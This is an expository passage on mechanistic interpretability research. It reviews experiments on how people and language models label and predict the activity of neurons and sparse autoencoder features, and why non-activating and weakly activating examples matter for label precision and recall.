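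Even varied tests can miss uncommon errors. If a label has a precision of 0.9, five random inputs that fit it have only a 41% chance of including a false alarm. The chance is probably lower if the labeler types the most typical examples that come to mind.

Live testing can't replace examples that the labeler would never think of. The neuron that Bricken and colleagues described, for example, responds to both academic citations and Korean text. Someone who had seen only the citations might test other citation styles, book titles and footnotes, but would have no reason to type anything in Korean.

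## Experiments in which people predict a unit's activity from examples

In the number puzzle, the experimenter made up the rule. Since 2020, researchers have run similar experiments with units inside real models, where nobody knows the rule in advance. Participants look at inputs that activate a unit and then say which of several new inputs also activates it. They don't have to write a label, so someone who understands a unit but can't describe it can still do well.

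### Choosing between two images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied GoogLeNet, an early image-recognition network. Their units were *channels*, each of which applies the same filter at every position in an image. They averaged a channel's responses across positions to get one activation per image.

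On one side of the screen, participants saw nine of the images that activated a unit most, and on the other, nine of those that activated it least. Two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, appeared between these *reference images*. Participants chose the one they thought strongly activated the unit, then learned whether they were right.

In the first experiment, ten people who knew about such networks did this for 45 units. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% of the time when they were *feature visualizations*, which are synthetic images that a computer adjusts to make a unit's activation as high or as low as possible. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment found no significant difference between experts and laypeople.

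These figures come from very easy questions, because the researchers wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how much each one activated a unit, then took that unit's test images from the 20 lowest-ranked photographs and 20 near the top.

### Taking away the least-activating images

After the first experiment, a few participants said that comparing the two sets of reference images had been crucial. If they could tell which test image belonged with the least-activating set, they chose the other one.

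In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues varied the reference images they showed to 10 experts and 13 laypeople. Participants saw either one or nine of the most-activating images, with or without the same number of least-activating ones. With photographs, accuracy was 73% when participants saw a single most-activating image and 91% when they saw nine of each kind. Adding least-activating images and showing more images of each kind both tended to improve accuracy, although some of the differences were not statistically significant.

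This is direct evidence that least-activating examples can help people predict a unit's activity, but weaker evidence that a labeler should see them. Adding least-activating images doubled the number of images on the screen, and Borowski and colleagues didn't test whether nine additional activating images would have helped as much. One of the two test images was also always a least-activating one, so the added references may have helped people recognize the wrong answer without teaching them anything about what activates the unit.

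Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can to some extent predict a unit's activity without seeing the images that activate it most. They kept the least-activating reference images but replaced the most-activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the unit. If people needed to know what activates a unit, their accuracy should have fallen to chance, which was 50%. It was 60.0% for units from one model (62 participants) and 53.6% for units from another (46 participants), both significantly above chance.

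So part of a high score can come from elimination, and how much depends on the model. An earlier study had scored the first model slightly higher than the second, 83% to 80%. When Colin and colleagues measured each score relative to its model's own baseline, the second model scored higher.

In one experiment, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and a feature visualization. They then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. The task was designed so that they could not answer by ruling out a wrong image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the most active point, the median scores for the six models ranged from 71 to 86.

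People can therefore learn where a feature is active from activating images alone, at least when the active regions are marked. The inactive parts of each image may have helped, just as unmarked words can help someone label a text feature. But the researchers had picked features that were important to the model's prediction for each test image. Participants never had to consider that a feature might be inactive on the whole image, so the task didn't test whether they would have expected it to activate on too many images.

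### Why least-activating images are a weak contrast

Some of the easiest units in the first experiment seemed to separate dogs from humans or food from cats. Suppose a unit's most-activating images show dogs and its least-activating images show humans. Someone who thinks the unit responds to dogs will choose the right test image, but so will someone who thinks it responds to pets, fur or four-legged animals. The images of humans don't rule out any of these labels, whereas an image of a wolf or a cat that didn't activate the unit would rule out some of them.

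The least-activating images differ most from the activating images in whatever the unit measures, and they often differ in many other ways too. A near miss, which shares most of its content with the activating images but doesn't activate the unit, would probably fall somewhere in the middle of the ranking, so participants would never see it.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit for feathers. The images that most activate it would probably show birds, which also have beaks and claws and often appear against leaves or sky. If the least-activating images show trucks, a labeler has no reason to prefer "feathers" to "birds". A close-up of a beak that doesn't activate the unit would count against "birds". A feathered hat that does activate it would show that "birds" is too narrow.

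Least-activating images also differ from images on which a unit's activation is zero. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the network set negative values to zero, so the lowest-ranked images had strongly negative activations. These images may have a theme of their own, which would help explain why people can use them to rule out a wrong answer.

SAE features have no such opposite end, because their activations are exactly zero on every input that doesn't activate them. "Bus stop" and a passage about wheat prices both have an activation of zero, so someone who wants close non-activating examples has to choose them another way, such as by their similarity to activating examples.

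### When the test images are less extreme

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the two-image task on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine vision models and more than 1,900 crowd workers. Participants again saw nine of the most-activating and nine of the least-activating images. Every condition included the least-activating images, so the study can't show what they contributed. The question was which set of references the strongly activating test image fit better. People can answer that by judging similarity, without forming any idea of what the unit does.

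With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. The researchers then made the questions about two of the models harder by taking the test images from less extreme points in the ranking, first the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then the 95th and the 85th. They kept the same kind of reference images.

Even the first step greatly reduced accuracy. With feature visualizations as references, accuracy fell almost to chance. Units that people could easily predict at the extremes did not reliably stay easy to predict.

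One possible explanation is that units respond to something different at lower activations, which would have made the reference images irrelevant to the harder questions. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which might have indicated this, but found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. That makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since what a unit responds to could change gradually.

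This result gives labelers a reason to be wary of relying on the strongest examples. People who had studied the very top of the ranking were much worse at recognizing images at the 99th percentile, even though those images activate a unit more than 99% of images do. However, making the test images less extreme also brought the two images in each pair closer together, which would make the choice harder whatever people had seen. The researchers did not try less extreme reference images, so we don't know how much those would have helped.

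An earlier experiment used pairs of nearly identical test images. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a unit in GoogLeNet and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square, placing it where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. To do this reliably, they needed to know which part of the picture mattered, for example whether a unit responded to a dog's eye or its whole face.

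The references were nine images that strongly activated the unit, and no condition included least-activating ones. Each of the five conditions had 50 crowd workers:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Photographs, feature visualizations, a mixture of both, or partly blurred photographs | 66–68% |

Activating examples therefore added only 6 to 8 percentage points to what people could guess from the test images alone. Always choosing the copy with the main object less covered would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers, so the workers' low scores probably weren't due to carelessness.

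In the partly blurred photographs, only the patch that affected the unit most was sharp, so they resemble the marked passages that labelers of text features see. Yet people predicted the unit's activity no better with them than with ordinary photographs. Marking the active part may not be enough if people can't tell which property of that part matters.

The same researchers also gave the original two-image task to crowd workers, who were 84% accurate with photographs. The drop from 84% to about 67% suggests that people who can tell very different images apart often can't say which detail activates a unit. Some of the drop may come from the references, because the original task also included least-activating ones. Covering part of an image may also weaken a unit's activation without eliminating it, so people were choosing between more and less activation. They tended to do better when the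 two copies differed more in activation.

The covered copies are close to the contrast a labeler needs, since they show the same scene with one part missing. But the researchers used them only as test questions, and didn't test whether showing people a few solved pairs first would improve their accuracy on new ones.

### Finding the intruder among five texts

Only the study with the clicking task used features that are spread over many neurons, as SAE features are; the others used individual channels or neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reports three experiments with a pool of 560 people, who found distributed features easier to interpret than single neurons in vision models, especially in the deepest layers.

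In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested whether people can recognize when a language model's SAE feature is active. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can distinguish activating from non-activating examples, and they question the assumption that a feature's meaning must fit into a short description.

Each question consisted of five passages of 32 tokens. Four activated the feature, and the judge had to find the one that did not, called the *intruder*. For a feature that responds to units of measurement, for example, the activating passages might mention "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat", while the intruder might be about walking a dog. Someone who guessed at random would be right 20% of the time.

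The researchers ranked each feature's activations and divided them into ten equal groups, or *deciles*. The four activating passages in a question always came from the same decile. Brackets marked the tokens that activated the feature. The intruder also had brackets, around random tokens, so that people could not identify it just by a lack of brackets.

The features came from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Across 105 features, people found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize the intruder, they recognized it in about 55% and 73% of the questions, respectively.

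People found the intruder more than 80% of the time for a third of the features and less than 30% of the time for one in seven. The scores for individual features are rough, because most are based on only 10 to 20 questions. If people find a feature's intruders 64% of the time on average, its score on ten questions could easily be 50% or 80%.

The judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves. They knew how they had built the questions, including that the brackets in the intruder were random, and they saw several questions about each feature. They mixed the features together to limit what they could learn from one question to the next. Still, people who knew less about SAEs or the test might have done worse. On a smaller set of 40 features, two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87, although each feature had only three to five questions.

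The researchers also gave questions about the same features to Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. People generally scored higher than the model, but the rank correlation between their scores was 0.83, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features identically. This suggests that a language model can estimate which features people will find easy, at least in this test. The correlation doesn't show that people or the model had worked out exactly when a feature activates, because both could have found the intruders from the same rough impression of the topic.

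#### Weak activations look different from strong ones

Intruders were harder to find among weakly activating passages, but people still did better than chance. In another version of the task, all five passages activated the feature, and the intruder came from a different decile. Only a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, did this version.

When four passages came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, the model picked out the weak one 51% of the time. If a feature's weak and strong activations had the same meaning, this figure should have been close to 20%.

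In the reverse case, with four weak passages and one strong one, the model chose the strong one only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong passage looked like the clearest example of whatever the weak ones had in common, so the model chose a weak one. Nobody gave this version of the task to people. If they see the same resemblance, adding weaker activations to a page could broaden a label without hiding its main idea.

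### What a correct choice can show

The intruder results show that people can often tell when a feature is active after seeing only four activating passages. Paulo and Belrose conclude that other activating examples are enough to decide whether a new example should activate the feature. That conclusion depends on which non-activating examples people have to reject.

The intruders came from passages that activated other features. These SAEs keep 32 features active at every token, so almost any passage activates some other feature. The intruders were therefore close to random text, and few of them would have resembled the activating passages.

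The invented "stop" feature shows what such a test can miss. Suppose the feature activates on 1 passage in 10,000, after "don't" or "won't", and a judge applies a fixed label to all five passages. If only one passage doesn't fit the label, the judge picks it. If several don't fit, the judge guesses among those, and if all five fit, the judge guesses among all five.

With its precision of 0.1, the label "the word *stop*" covers only about 9 in 10,000 random intruders, so the judge almost always finds the intruder. The label "*stop* after *don't*", with its recall of 0.6, leaves out each activating passage with probability 0.4. The judge's expected accuracy is then

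(1 − 0.6⁵) / (5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46

The last column of the table gives the results when every intruder contains a phrase like "bus stop".

| Label | Precision | Recall | Accuracy with random intruders | Accuracy with "bus stop" intruders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| "the word *stop*" | 0.1 | 1 | 99.9% | 20% |
| "*stop* after *don't*" | 1 | 0.6 | 46% | 46% |

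A label that is wrong about nine in ten of the passages it covers does almost as well as the correct one when the intruders are random, and only close intruders reveal the error. A later section covers automated tests that use close non-activating texts in this way.

The random brackets may have made the task even easier. If the brackets surround "kg", "tons", "days" and "hours" in four passages and "was" in the fifth, a judge can find the intruder without deciding whether the feature responds to units of measurement or to any noun that follows a number. A passage with brackets around "sheep" in "ten sheep" would distinguish between the two labels.

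A correct choice also doesn't show that the judge could put the rule into words. Paulo and Belrose compared the human scores with scores from two tests of written labels, both taken by a language model. In a detection test, the model reads a label and predicts which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it uses the label to predict whether the marked tokens activate the feature. Across the 105 features, human accuracy at finding intruders correlated with the detection scores at 0.48 and with the fuzzing scores at 0.77.

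The lower figure suggests that a feature people can recognize doesn't always get a label that works. But a language model judged those labels, and people might have written better ones. The gap between the two figures may also exist simply because fuzzing and the intruder task both mark tokens, while detection does not.

The judges in the real experiment had no fixed label and could change their minds as they read. A close intruder might therefore have helped them find the right rule as well as testing whether they knew it.

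## Studies of labels that people write or rate

People could recognize a feature in the intruder test without describing it, but people who use labels rely on the description. Researchers have studied labels by asking people to rate existing ones, usually written by machines, and by asking experts to write their own.

### Rating more than the strongest activations

In the usual crowd study, raters see only inputs that activate the feature, so the study measures recall, and labels that are too broad are still rated highly. These inputs are also the ones that activate the feature most strongly, so labels that are too narrow can be rated highly too.

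In *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw a neuron's label and 15 images and selected the images that showed the labeled concept. The images came from the neuron's whole activation range, including images that activated it little or not at all. The researchers used the selections to estimate the correlation between the presence of the concept and the neuron's activation. This correlation falls if the concept appears in images that barely activate the neuron (false alarms) or is missing from images that strongly activate it (misses).

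For a rare feature that is either on or off, the correlation is approximately

√(precision × recall)

Suppose again that the five strongest activations of the invented "stop" feature all follow "don't". The usual study would give all three of these labels a perfect score, but the correlation separates them:

| Label | Share of the five strongest activations covered | Precision | Recall | Approximate correlation |
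|---|---|---|---|---|
| "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "*stop* after *don't*" | 100% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| "the word *stop*" | 100% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.32 |

### How rating errors hide rare concepts

Measuring this correlation directly is expensive. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, rating all 50,000 images in a dataset for one neuron and one label would cost about $600, and evaluating a few thousand neurons could cost $1 million. Crowd workers also have an estimated error rate of about 23%.

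That error rate is a serious problem when a concept is rare. Suppose that a label describes a neuron perfectly and that the concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images. A worker who is wrong 23% of the time would select about 39 of those 50 images and about 11,500 of the others. If the neuron is either on or off, its correlation with the worker's answers would be 0.04, whereas a worker who made no mistakes would give a correlation of 1. A majority vote among nine such error-prone workers, if their mistakes were independent, would raise the correlation only to 0.16.

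More careful raters would help. Three of the researchers rated images for the ten neurons they used to validate their methods. Their agreement with one another was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the crowd workers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the main study, the workers' agreement was below 0.3 for both models, perhaps partly because some labels were vague.

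The researchers reduced the effect of mistakes by combining three ratings of each image with Bayes' rule. If a concept has a 5% chance of appearing in an image and raters are wrong 23% of the time, the concept has a 66% chance of being present when all three raters select the image and a 15% chance when only two do. A majority vote would treat the concept as present in both cases. In another version, the starting probability came from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text.

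They also needed fewer images, because they chose them more carefully. A uniform random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of including none of the 50 that show the concept. The researchers instead used *importance sampling*, which means drawing informative inputs more often and then correcting for having done so. They used SigLIP to estimate which images showed the concept, then drew images in proportion to how much each was likely to contribute to the correlation. For a rare concept, this favors images that seem to fit the label, including visual equivalents of "bus stop", on which the neuron activates less than average.

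To correct for the uneven selection, they weighted each image by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability of being drawn. An image that was 100 times as likely to be drawn counted a hundredth as much. They drew a fifth of the images uniformly, so that images SigLIP had missed could still appear. The method depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. When SigLIP did little better than guessing, importance sampling was hardly more accurate than uniform sampling.

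Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed about 13-fold, and using Bayes' rule to combine the ratings reduced the number of ratings needed per image about 3-fold. Together, the two methods cut the cost of evaluating 1,000 labels from about $90,000 to $2,160.

### Which labeling methods did worse

The main study compared five automatic labeling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image-recognition models. The table shows each method's average correlation, first using SigLIP's guesses as the starting probabilities and then using the same starting probability for every image.

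| Method | Using SigLIP's guesses | Using the same probability for every image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| DnD | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations did best. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests this is because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range of a neuron's activations. MAIA and DnD, which use language models, did no better than simpler methods. The paper attributes this to the uneven quality of their labels and to their focus on strongly activating images, which makes the labels too specific.

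This fits the theory section's prediction that people and machines will write overly narrow labels if they treat the strongest examples as typical. But the correlations can't confirm it, because both misses and false alarms lower them, and the five methods differ in other ways.

The size of the lead is also uncertain. The winning version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to find labels, so an evaluation that also uses SigLIP may favor it. When every image had the same starting probability, this version of Linear Explanations was still significantly better than INVERT, MAIA and DnD on both models, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant.

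### When experts write the labels

That study used only automatic methods. In a project from a fall 2025 research program, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared machine-written labels with labels by experts who could test their ideas on the model. They used features from an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

They first examined labels for 50 features from Delphi, EleutherAI's labeling software, and judged 19 of them to be faulty:

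| Problem | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described inputs when the feature was better explained by its effect on the model's output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

One of the factually wrong labels described a feature as detecting "short substrings", when it activated on tokens ending in "u". One of the overlong labels listed days of the week and time ranges in 89 words. The researchers' own 14-word version described temporal information in formal event announcements.

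Of the 50 labels, 38% failed, but only nine were too broad, too narrow or factually wrong about the inputs. The other failed labels fell short because the researchers also wanted labels to be readable and to mention effects on the model's output. Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the overly broad or narrow labels to automated methods that rely on the strongest activations without exploring weaker ones or negative cases. They did not test this explanation by changing only the examples.

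The researchers then compared three sets of labels for 27 features. Interpretability experts wrote the first set using Neuronpedia's live testing, and they could also *steer* the model by artificially raising or lowering a feature's activation to see how the output changed. Delphi generated the second set, and an automated agent with tools similar to the experts' generated the third. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, judged all the labels.

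| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts' labels had the best average score on only one of the 27 features.

An earlier comparison, published by EleutherAI in 2024, was more favorable to human labelers. One of its researchers labeled 35 features of GPT-2, and EleutherAI concluded that language models' explanations were similar to his. It noted that people don't always write labels to score well on detection and fuzzing, and that labels people consider good might need different measures.

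### Are the experts' labels worse, or just harder to use?

Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the experts' labels are better than their scores suggest. More than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than the top ones, and the weaker ones often look different and much noisier. An expert who considers them adds qualifications, which may make the label more accurate but harder for the machine judge to apply. The simpler explanation is that the experts' labels are worse at predicting when a feature activates.

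One example strongly supports the first explanation. Delphi labeled a feature "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Every passage that fits the shorter label also fits the longer one, so the longer label should score much worse only if many of the non-activating passages contained "thus far" or "to date", and those phrases are uncommon. The judge most likely misapplied the longer label.

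In another example, an expert wrote that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the feature's inputs scored 85.5%. The expert may have been right about what the feature does, but the judge had to work out which passages would lead the model to expect such a word. Delphi's label was more useful for someone who wants to know when the feature activates.

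The embedding scores are nearly equal, but the experts' labels could still be worse, because this test can't show whether a label has the right limits. The test, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, doesn't require a judge to apply the label. A separate model turns the label and each passage into lists of numbers, and the score depends on whether activating passages are more similar to the label than non-activating ones are. A label with the right topic and the wrong limits could therefore score well.

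The results for different kinds of features give some reason to doubt that noise in the weaker activations explains the gap. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the 27 features by how much of their activation came from a single token. Labels for features concentrated on one token should need the fewest qualifications, yet Delphi's average lead over the experts was 19.5 percentage points for the five most concentrated features and 16.7 for the five most diffuse. The groups are too small to settle the question, and the "so far" example shows that the judge could make mistakes even with a fairly simple label.

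Delphi's labels may also have been easier for the judge to use because the judge and Delphi both used Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent used the same model, and Parkhamchuk and Payne report that its labels became more like Delphi's as they revised its instructions, because labels in that style scored well.

They also suggest that the features themselves limit how well any label can score, and count the experts' poor results as weak evidence for this. Paulo and Belrose point out that tests of labels can't easily separate the quality of the label and the judge from how interpretable the feature is. But all three methods labeled the same 27 features, so a limit set by the features can't explain why the experts scored 27 points lower than Delphi on detection.

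Giving people both sets of labels and the same new passages would help decide between the explanations. If people predict activations better with the experts' labels while the machine judge does worse, the judge is the problem. If people also do worse with the experts' labels, those labels are less predictive. Scoring the experts' labels again without their qualifications would show whether the qualifications confused the judge.

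It would also help to report hit rates and false-alarm rates separately. One expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection, which is below chance, although it did well when people tested it by hand. EleutherAI's original test used 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages for each feature, so a judge who rejected every passage would be right 29% of the time. If the newer test used a similar mix and scored the share of correct answers, the judge may have rejected almost every passage, either because the label was much too narrow or because the judge couldn't tell how to apply it.

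The test passages matter too. An expert whose label correctly excluded "bus stop" would gain almost nothing from it on random non-activating passages.

Even if the experts' labels turn out to be better, the comparison can't show whether live testing improved them. Finding out would require a second group of experts to label the same features without live testing.

### When experts compare similar features

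Experts can also find close non-activating examples by looking at a similar feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool that shows pairs of similar features side by side. Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience used it to check the features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the tool had labels from three language models and 20 activating examples, five from each of four levels of activation strength.

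One expert compared a feature that activated on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford" with another that activated only on "state". The first seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state". Its examples alone would have supported the label "words beginning with *sta*", which is too broad. The expert learned from the second feature's examples to look for "state".

This is the most direct example so far of a person noticing a false alarm by looking beyond a feature's own activating examples. But the second feature's examples show only that "state" activates that feature. The expert inferred that "state" doesn't activate the first feature because the word didn't appear in the first feature's examples. The inference is reasonable because "state" is a common word, and running the word through the model would test it.

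The tool was less helpful for finding false alarms when no similar feature revealed them. To call a feature well explained, experts had to decide that its label matched the activating examples and separated them from non-activating ones. The tool displayed activating examples, but information about non-activating ones came mainly from automated scores, such as detection scores. One expert ignored these scores, another said they had little influence, and the third looked at them but never changed a judgment because of them. One expert asked for a way to type in text and see whether the feature activated, because the fixed examples left some questions unanswered.

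Reading a summary of the machine's labels before the examples may also have influenced one expert, who later reversed three judgments. For one feature, the summary was "missing". The expert found few matches in the examples and rejected the labels, but later noticed phrases that fit, such as "citation omitted". The two experts who read the examples first didn't make this kind of mistake, but three people are too few to show that the order caused the difference.

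Kim and colleagues also checked the experts' answers on 233 features by comparing them with categories that one of the researchers assigned with help from Claude Opus 4.8, another language model. The two most common categories were features with good labels and features whose activations had no coherent pattern.

A simple rule based on the automated scores correctly identified 84% of the features with good labels but only 10% of those with no pattern. It wrongly classified 58% of the features with no pattern as well explained. The experts correctly identified 55–75% of the features with good labels and 67–87% of those with no pattern. The experts' figures include predictions by a classifier trained on each expert's answers, and these predictions were less accurate than the answers themselves.

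So people seem to catch bad features that automated scoring misses, but also to reject more good labels. The experts may have been better at spotting problems, or only more cautious. The reference answers were also one researcher's judgments, based on the same evidence the experts used. If that evidence didn't show that a label was too broad, both the researcher and the experts could have missed it.

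### The experiment nobody has done

No published study seems to have randomly assigned human labelers to see different examples and then measured the precision and recall of their labels. The closest is the experiment by Borowski and colleagues described in the previous section. It varied whether people saw least-activating images, but it measured their predictions rather than labels.

A direct test could give four groups of labelers the same number of examples. Two groups would see only activating examples, one group the strongest ones and one a random sample. The remaining two would see the same kinds of activating examples along with non-activating examples that closely resemble them.

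The researchers would then measure hits and false alarms on new inputs, including weak activations and close non-activating examples. If four groups each labeled 100 image neurons, crowd ratings of the 400 labels would cost about $860 at the price per label in *Beyond Top Activations*. Ratings for SAE features in language models might cost more, because many of these features are rarer and the researchers would need a text model to replace SigLIP.

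## Experiments that change the examples shown to automated labelers

Language models now write most feature labels, and researchers can vary the examples much more cheaply with them than with human labelers. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labeling a million features costs $200, which works out to about 20 cents for a thousand labels.

### From activations to a label

Paulo and colleagues released Delphi, and their procedure has four steps:

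1. Collect activations. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each SAE feature activated.
2. Choose examples. For each feature, they selected 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each.
3. Ask for a description. The language model Llama 3.1 70B read the passages, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and wrote a short label.
4. Score the label. A judge model used it to predict activations on new passages, in the detection and fuzzing tests.

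Non-activating passages appear only in the last step, after the label is final. In the third step, the model is prompted to describe whatever the examples have in common and may ignore uninformative ones.

That prompt also has a worked example with the three idioms quoted earlier, including "over the moon". Its sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". But three activating passages can't show that the feature doesn't activate on a negative idiom like "kicked the bucket", so the part about positive sentiment is a guess.

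### The strongest examples or the whole range

Paulo and colleagues tested what happens when only the second step changes. For more than 500 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, they showed the labeler either the strongest activating passages, a random sample of activating passages, or a fixed number from each tenth of the activation range. They scored each label on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 non-activating ones. These are the median scores:

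| Activating passages shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Fixed number from each tenth | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between features. Even with the same sampling method, the middle half of the detection scores spans about 0.2.

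The medians were similar, but the two kinds of labels led to different errors. Labels based on the strongest passages were better at rejecting non-activating passages than labels based on the whole range, but they missed more of the activating ones, especially those with weak activations. The whole-range labels were sometimes too broad. This resembles the shift in caution described earlier, in which hits and false alarms fall together.

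One feature shows how labeling from only the strongest activations can fail. When shown only the passages that activated the feature most strongly, the labeler described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When shown passages from the whole range of activation strengths, the labeler added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The wider label scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74.

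For the second feature, the strongest passages led to a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89. Passages from the whole range of strengths seem to have confused the labeler, which wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That describes almost any English sentence, and the label scored 0.54, barely better than chance.

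The test itself favors broad labels because its non-activating passages are chosen at random. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, detection accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of non-activating passages that the judge rejects. Suppose the invented "stop" feature activates on 1 passage in 10,000 and the judge makes no mistakes. The label "*stop* after *don't*" would score 80%, because it misses 40% of the activating passages. "The word *stop*" would score almost 100%, although nine in ten of the passages it covers don't activate the feature. Only extremely vague labels, like the one about prepositions, lose many points for being too broad. The whole-range labels may therefore have had more false alarms than their scores suggest.

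This suggests that non-activating examples could help most when the activating ones are varied. Non-activating passages can't correct the narrow labels that the strongest passages lead to. But a labeler that also sees "buff" and "Buffy" has to widen its label, and the activating examples alone don't show how far. It might write "words beginning with *buff*". If the feature doesn't activate on "buffet" or "Buffalo", a passage with either word would show that this label is too broad. Paulo and colleagues did not test this combination.

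### Why strong examples can also lead to broad labels

Labels from standard methods can also be too broad. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) discuss a Gemma 2 9B feature whose Neuronpedia label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". They had a language model write a text to fit this label, and it wrote instructions for an HTML template, which did not activate the feature. Their own method's label named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries. A text written from that label produced an activation of 135.54, above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 80.589.

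In another case, GPT-5 had labeled a feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it, but a list of invented film titles containing the word "Hates" did.

Top-activating examples can therefore lead a labeler to either kind of error, depending partly on how abstractly it describes them. Given the same Dart code, one labeler might write "asynchronous functions in Dart" and another "programming".

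He and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the problem, but their averages suggest that it is common. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they measured how well texts written from each label activated the feature:

| Labels from | Score |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labeler, GPT-4o mini | 21% |
| GPT-5, on Neuronpedia | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on Neuronpedia | 40% |
| SAEExplainer | 46% |

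The features themselves may cause some of these failures, since they don't always activate on new texts that resemble their activating examples. But that can't explain the gaps between labelers, and using a stronger model almost doubled the score. A poor label may therefore reflect the labeler's ability as well as the examples it saw.

### Adding non-activating examples to the prompt

The simplest remedy is to show the labeler some non-activating examples. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) does this for a *crosscoder*, which is similar to an SAE but describes several layers of a model at once. The paper reports giving GPT-4o the 10 tokens that most activated each feature and 15 tokens with an activation of zero, each with five tokens of context on either side.

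GPT-4o also judged the labels on new tokens. For one version of the crosscoder, it accepted 88% of the top-activating tokens and rejected 92% of the non-activating ones. But only about 20 of the crosscoder's 1,536 features are active on a typical token, so the average feature is active on about 1.3% of tokens. At that rate, if the judge accepted 8% of non-activating tokens, only about 13% of the tokens it accepted would activate the feature. Some of the false alarms are probably the judge's mistakes, but the result is not evidence that 15 arbitrary non-activating tokens are enough to make labels precise.

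The printed instructions may also have limited the benefit. They tell GPT-4o that it will see examples on which the feature is active, but don't mention the non-activating examples or explain how to use them.

Two other projects use a more varied selection of activating examples:

- Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the labeler 10 random activating phrases and 10 random non-activating ones. They used the labels to search and compare collections of text.
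- Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, sampled documents from several levels of activation and from a group that did not activate the feature. They used 10 documents per feature in total, so the labeler can have seen only a few non-activating ones.

None of these three papers seems to report how the labels would have scored without the non-activating examples. Delphi also has an option for *contrastive* prompts, which include non-activating examples, but Paulo and colleagues don't report testing it.

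Jiang and colleagues came closest to a comparison when they relabeled all the features of an SAE from the company Goodfire. Searches that relied on the labels then worked better on texts similar to those used for relabeling. But the new labels replaced Goodfire's own, so the improvement could have come from the choice of texts or the labeling method as a whole.

Random non-activating examples may not help a labeler much, because a plausible label seldom fits any of them. They could still keep the labeler from choosing a label like the one about prepositions, which fits nearly every passage.

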